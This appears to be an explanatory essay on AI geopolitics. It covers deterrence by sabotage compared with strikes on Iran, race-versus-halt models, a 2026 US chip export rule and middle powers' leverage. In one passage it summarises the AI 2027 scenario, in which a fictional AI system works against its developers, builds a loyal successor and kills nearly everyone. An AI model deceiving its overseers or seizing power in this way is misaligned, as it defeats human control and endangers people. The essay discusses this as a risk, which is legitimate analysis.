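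In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Iran's Natanz nuclear site, and Iran blamed Israel. Within days Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent, its highest level up to then. Weapons use uranium enriched to roughly 90 percent.

After the bombing in June 2025, Trump said the attacks had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear sites. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to the nuclear programme at a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. Iran then kept international inspectors away from the bombed sites, and the inspectors lost track of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, partly to stop the nuclear programme.

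Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to the American action against Iran. That action shows that a powerful state will sometimes attack before a rival gets a decisive weapon. But Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, and the attackers still had to strike again. The 2015 nuclear agreement achieved more for a time. Iran removed about two thirds of its centrifuges and shipped out nearly all its enriched uranium, and inspectors could check both. The threat of attack and years of sanctions probably helped persuade Iran to negotiate, but Iran also got concessions in return. After the United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran gradually abandoned the limits.

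A delay of one or two years would matter more in AI than it did in these cases, because it is longer than the American lead. It would also be harder to achieve, because a company can keep copies of its models and methods in many places, while a reactor and the rare materials inside it can be destroyed by bombing.

### A halt, a hidden race or a war

Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, estimates a roughly 25 percent chance that threats or attacks of this kind will slow AI development by at least six months. This is the product of three probabilities: 70 percent that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, 60 percent that, if it does, China will carry out sabotage that causes such a delay, and 60 percent that, if that happens, the United States will back down.

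His first number is the easiest to question. Mazarr finds that neither government is thinking this way so far, and that Chinese experts see AI as a gradual contest in which wide use matters as much as having the best model. If that number were 30 percent instead of 70, the result would be about 11 percent. An obvious leap in AI could quickly raise it again, and so could a war over Taiwan, because attacks on data centres would seem less extreme once the two countries were fighting.

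American advisers are mostly suggesting ways to withstand sabotage. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for Washington to commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if another state steals a model or attacks AI infrastructure. Mazarr proposes that the United States hide, disperse and defend parts of its AI industry, and that both countries formally promise not to attack each other's projects. Frelinger and Mueller also recommend making the industry more resilient in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), and they state that their strategy would not restrict the pace of AI. These measures would make a surprise attack less tempting, but they would also remove some of the pressure to slow down and make AI projects harder to inspect.

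Threats alone are more likely to produce a secretive race than a halt. Iraq and Iran both hid more of their work after attacks, and the United States and China have far more money and expertise to hide theirs. War is less likely than a hidden race while both governments doubt that superintelligence is close, but the danger of war would rise if one became convinced that it was about to lose the race and that hacking could no longer prevent this.

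Threats could do more to bring about a halt if they enforced limits both governments already wanted. MIRI would set the limit much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at large concentrations of compute, where violations are easier to see and there is more time to respond. Delaney adds that if China were frightened enough to sabotage American AI, it would probably also agree to limit its own. If China made that offer along with the threat, an American president could accept a mutual slowdown without giving China the lead.

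## Will governments have to choose a side?

Some people who say that governments will have to choose a side on AI mean that the United States and China must either race or halt, because nothing in between can last. Others mean that every other country must join an American or a Chinese camp. Either claim could be true without the other. The United States and China could settle on a slow, supervised pace and still divide the world between them, or they could race while smaller countries kept trading with both.

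### The argument that nothing in between can last

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) argues in detail that superpowers will race unless an agreement stops them. It assumes that AI will take over the key steps in AI research. A country's progress would then depend on how good its best AI is at improving AI, so the country with the best AI would keep extending its lead until it could overpower everyone else.

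The paper then works out what each kind of country would do if no agreement prevented the development of dangerous AI.

| Country | Likely strategy | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| **Leading superpower** | Push on to superintelligence | It may provoke an attack or lose control of its AI |
| **Trailing superpower** | Try to catch up, or attack the leader's programme | Waiting makes its position worse |
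| **Supplier of chips or machinery, such as Taiwan, the Netherlands or South Korea** | Refuse to supply them | Superpowers could probably replace it within a handful of years |
| **Middle power with nuclear weapons** | Threaten to use them if AI development goes too far | "Too far" is hard to define, and the threat can't start small |
| **Other middle powers** | Join a superpower and hope that it wins | The winner could do what it liked with them |

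The paper predicts that if superintelligence is feasible, the race will end in one of three ways: one superpower dominates the world, a losing superpower starts a major war, or people lose control of AI.

The paper assumes that there is no effective agreement, so it does not show that an agreed slowdown would fail. It does suggest that, without an agreement, the two countries could not compete indefinitely at a moderate pace. Its conclusions are much less certain about what happens if progress levels off before AI can automate research. It warns of mass unemployment, manipulation by persuasive AI and weapons that undermine nuclear deterrence in that case, but makes no detailed forecast.

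### The two endings of AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a story with two endings. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research. In September 2027 its staff find evidence that their newest system is working against them. The news leaks in October, and a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the system while a Chinese company is only about two months behind.

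In the race ending, they keep using the AI system, and it builds a successor that is loyal to it. The American and Chinese governments give their AI systems more and more power because they fear each other, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone.

In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts the system, brings in outside experts and switches to AI whose reasoning people can read. Washington also gives OpenBrain the computing power of its American competitors, which helps it stay ahead during the slowdown. The United States then speeds up again and reaches superintelligence, controlled by a small group of people.

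Even the slowdown ending is therefore a short delay within a race, and it was not presented as a recommendation. The story shows how much depends on the size of the lead, though a story cannot show how likely either ending is. In early December 2026 the real American lead was six to nine months, which would give a president more time to be careful than the committee had.

### If AI spreads slowly

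Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, reject this whole picture in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They point out that a new AI method changes little until companies build products with it and organisations change how they work. Factories took decades to get most of the benefit of electricity, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and retrain the workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades too, with people still in control.

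They would govern AI much as governments handle other technologies, with safety rules for particular industries and better defences against misuse. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted developers, since this would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on those developers' security. If they are right, governments have many stable choices between racing and halting, just as countries can regulate medicines differently without having to ban them.

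But AI could spread slowly through hospitals and factories while advancing quickly inside the companies that build it. An AI company can use AI in its own research without having to persuade a cautious customer. By 2026 AI agents were already doing much of the engineering behind new models. Slow experiments and a shortage of chips still limit research and could prevent a sudden advance in the lab, but slow adoption elsewhere is weak evidence against one.

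### Which assumption matters most

The case against a middle position rests mainly on the worry that the leader's advantage will keep growing. It also rests on worries that rivals cannot see each other's progress and that there is little time to act.

Suppose the United States and China agree to work at half speed, but one of them secretly works at full speed for six months before the other finds out. The cheater gains a lead of three months of full-speed progress. If AI capability doubles every year at full speed, the cheater ends up about 19 percent ahead, and the other country can respond by speeding up. If capability doubles every month, the cheater's AI is eight times as capable. The agreement could survive the smaller advantage, but a country might break it to gain the larger one.

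Quick detection can make up for some of this. Even if capability doubled every month, a cheat caught after one month would be only about 41 percent ahead. Without an agreement, however, seeing a rival's progress can increase the risk of conflict. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that a trailing superpower is more likely to attack if it can tell it is about to lose.

More time would help governments build inspection equipment, but it would not remove the danger if one country's advantage later began to grow out of control.

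The assumption of a growing advantage also has the least evidence behind it. Amadori and colleagues trace it to several influential people in the debate, including Amodei, who wrote in 2025 that a temporary lead could become a durable one. But even if the gap in capability grows, the rival may stay the same number of months behind and catch up once progress levels off. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, RAND's Sytsma models whether a country that reaches AGI first turns its early lead into lasting economic dominance.

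Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) separates three questions that people often answer together: whether AI is heading for superintelligence, whether rivals can quickly copy a breakthrough, and whether China is determined to win at the frontier. Answering each with yes or no gives eight possible worlds. Governments would have to choose between racing and halting in at most two of them, those where superintelligence is coming and rivals cannot copy it in time.

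Governments may still act as if they were in one of those two scenarios. Rendall and colleagues warn that the mere possibility of an intelligence explosion could set off an arms race. Fear could also lead governments to hold back, since Roussel and colleagues find that two selfish states will both pause if they think losing control of AI would be bad enough.

A managed slowdown would be most likely to last if it stopped AI from improving itself without close supervision. Countries could still build and sell better models, while a rule like Amodei's proposed waiting period would keep a small lead from growing too quickly for anyone to respond. But inspectors would find it hard to check whether countries were complying.

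### The chip rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, BIS, the US Commerce Department's export control bureau, announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around the chip controls by renting chips in other countries (BIS 2026). The rule, which took effect three days later, is some of the best evidence for the idea of two camps.

One part of the rule applies everywhere. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that an exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will give Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, far fewer than a company would use to train a frontier model. Data centres already above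 the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

Another part requires exporters to get a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the buyer or its parent company is headquartered in the United States. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the US government can add more countries.

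The owner of a large data centre in Malaysia now faces something close to a choice between Chinese tenants and a steady supply of American chips. The Malaysian government does not face such a choice, because it can still trade with China, let its companies use Chinese models and join organisations that China leads. But Washington can put pressure on governments too. According to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*, when US officials decide on licences, they will consider how well a country enforces export controls and cooperates with Washington. They may also consider import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion.

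The exemption for American buyers gives Amazon, Microsoft and Google an advantage over local companies, as The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* points out. So a country that wants its own data centre industry could lose some of it to American companies even if it cooperates fully.

Singapore responded by cooperating without formally taking a side. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying the government did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to break other countries' laws. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help American officials check how data centres in Singapore used their chips, but said his government does not enforce other countries' export controls. HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that Singapore accounted for 22 percent of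 Nvidia's reported revenue in 2025, although only 1 percent of the chips were used there. Most went straight to other countries, so Singapore can accept checks at home without giving up much computing power.

Malaysia has more to lose because it has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021. Its trade minister told data centre operators to comply.

Okun and Viterale (2026), in *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies*, write that companies in both countries have tried to belong to the American and Chinese technology industries at once, but that this is getting harder. Governments have more room to avoid choosing. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes how South Korea, Singapore and India do so by delaying decisions, siding with one power only on some issues, and acting as go-betweens when others disagree about rules. Singapore's response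 to the chip rule is a good example of siding with Washington on a single issue.

American policy also changes too often to make a full commitment attractive. In the same week as the rule, Trump suggested that Nvidia might sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. If a government drove out its Chinese customers to please Washington, American companies might then sell to those customers directly.

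The rule holds China back without slowing American developers, so it is a measure for winning a race. But exporters must now get records of who uses the chips in foreign data centres, and governments would need similar information to verify a halt in AI development. The exemption for American companies would have to end before Beijing could accept such records as fair.

### What the two powers offer

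Washington can also offer AI technology to countries that move closer to it. In July 2025 Trump ordered his officials to promote and help pay for exports of complete AI packages, which combine chips, models, security and applications. One stated aim of the order is to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

The United Arab Emirates gave up hopes of full technological independence in return for privileged access to American AI. In *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), Chatham House says it thinks the country's money and energy won it large concessions. Washington still supervises this access. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to the Emirates, except in deals between approved organisations.

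China offers other governments cheap open models and a bigger say in making the rules. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2025, a year before its launch. A government could join the organization, run Chinese models and still buy American chips, so membership is weak evidence that a country has sided with China.

Few countries could avoid depending on the United States or China. Segal reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power and China 15 percent, leaving 10 percent for everyone else. Clingendael, a Dutch think tank, describes a future scenario in which countries are so dependent that they "either work for and obey America or China". The scenario is meant to encourage European investment, and Southeast Asian countries have not become that dependent.

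*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* uses the term "Vassal's Wager" for a smaller country's decision to join a superpower in the hope that it wins the race to superintelligence. The smaller country needs the superpower to build superintelligence first, keep control of it, avoid a major war and then respect the smaller country's independence. If each of these has a 70 percent chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is 24 percent.

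But staying neutral would not protect a country from a war or a loss of control either. An alliance might lead the winner to treat the country better, but it might also help the country's patron race faster. The bad odds therefore give a country more reason to try to stop the race than to stay out of it.

Forethought expects American companies to build superintelligence, and suggests that democracies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea bargain for a share of the benefits while the United States still needs their help against China. But the United States would have to keep its promises after it no longer needed these allies. Ukraine, for example, accepted written security assurances in 1994 and could not rely on them 20 years later.

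Other proposals would make middle powers less dependent. Reed reports that Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, estimates a group of democracies could build its own frontier models for about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, slightly more than all private American investment in AI in 2024, and American spending has risen since. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a shared project similar to Airbus or the physics laboratory CERN. Either project would give its members more independence but also add another competitor at the frontier, which usually makes a race more dangerous.

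Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, considers full independence unattainable and prefers small partnerships between countries with different strengths. These partnerships would cost less than pursuing independence and would not necessarily create another competitor in the AI race.

### What middle powers could withhold

| Leverage | Who has it | Main weakness |
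|---|---|---|
| **Chips and chipmaking machines** | Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan | Most of them depend on American protection |
| **Energy and money** | Gulf states | Companies can build and borrow elsewhere |
| **Customers** | The European Union, India | Companies can keep developing models they do not sell there |
| **Votes** | Most of the world | The United States and China can veto binding UN action |

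Control of chipmaking is by far the strongest leverage other countries have over the United States and China. If Taiwan stopped making advanced AI chips and the Netherlands stopped selling the machines that print them, both superpowers would struggle to expand their computing power for years. But they would keep the chips they already had, and both would have a strong reason to build their own factories. Taiwan also has the most to lose from a quarrel with Washington. In practice, the United States has used its allies' position in the supply chain to restrict China, and the MATCH Act would press the Netherlands and Japan to go further.

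The European Union's AI Act applies to developers that want European customers, wherever they are based. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models must test them, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue and can order a dangerous model off the European market.

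Despite those powers, the act does not cap what a model can do. It mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so a company could keep its most capable system for its own research. Military AI is exempt. MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, would ban training runs starting at a tenth of the size that triggers the European rules on systemic risk. To help bring about a halt, the EU would have to threaten to shut out companies that kept building stronger models anywhere. If it carried out that threat, European businesses would also lose access to those companies' existing models.

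Middle powers are numerous enough to win votes at the UN. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed a scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel can tell governments about the risks but cannot stop anyone from training a model. The Security Council can pass binding resolutions, but the United States and China can each veto them.

Middle powers also want different things. When the Security Council discussed AI in September 2026, Pakistan warned against safety measures that would deny countries technology. A government with little AI of its own may fear being left behind more than it fears superintelligence. It would need a promise of access to AI before it supported a halt.

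### Could they press for a halt?

Countries without nuclear weapons helped start two of the main efforts to control them. After an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat in 1954, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for all testing to stop. A partial ban came only nine years later, after the Cuban missile crisis. Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, began campaigning in 1958 for an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The General Assembly unanimously backed his idea in 1961, seven years before the NPT was signed.

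These countries also changed the text of the NPT. The American and Soviet draft of 1967 contained no binding duty to pursue disarmament, and Mexico and others pushed successfully for one. They could bargain because the superpowers wanted them to promise never to build a bomb.

They achieved much less when the nuclear powers wanted nothing from them. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty that bans nuclear weapons completely. It took effect in 2021, but none of the nine nuclear powers has joined.

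Middle powers that want to halt AI are closer to those 122 countries. Few of them could build frontier AI, so a promise not to build it would mean little to Washington or Beijing. Leicht's project would give its members something to give up, but they would first have to spend heavily to join the race.

Some opponents of superintelligence want middle powers to use trade instead. Their proposed agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population. Members would not sell AI hardware to non-members or buy AI services from them, and would add sanctions if non-members continued dangerous research. The European Union and India together could roughly reach both thresholds. If other countries then joined to avoid losing trade, the superpowers might eventually lose less by joining than by staying out.

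The European Union and India would lose a lot at the start by cutting themselves off from the best American and Chinese AI. Washington could respond with tariffs or offer individual members better terms to leave the coalition. The proposal also works only if the coalition forms early. A superpower that believed it was months from superintelligence might accept almost any temporary loss of trade. The proposal's most extreme measure, a claimed right to use force in self-defence, would then carry the same danger of war as sabotage between the superpowers.

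Middle powers would have far more influence if Washington and Beijing already wanted to stop. The two would need Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan to keep chips away from anyone else who tried to build superintelligence, and those countries could ask for a share of AI's benefits in return. A country that both governments trusted, perhaps Singapore, could host the neutral data centre where each checked the other's work, though it would be a much less plausible choice if it had already sided with either.
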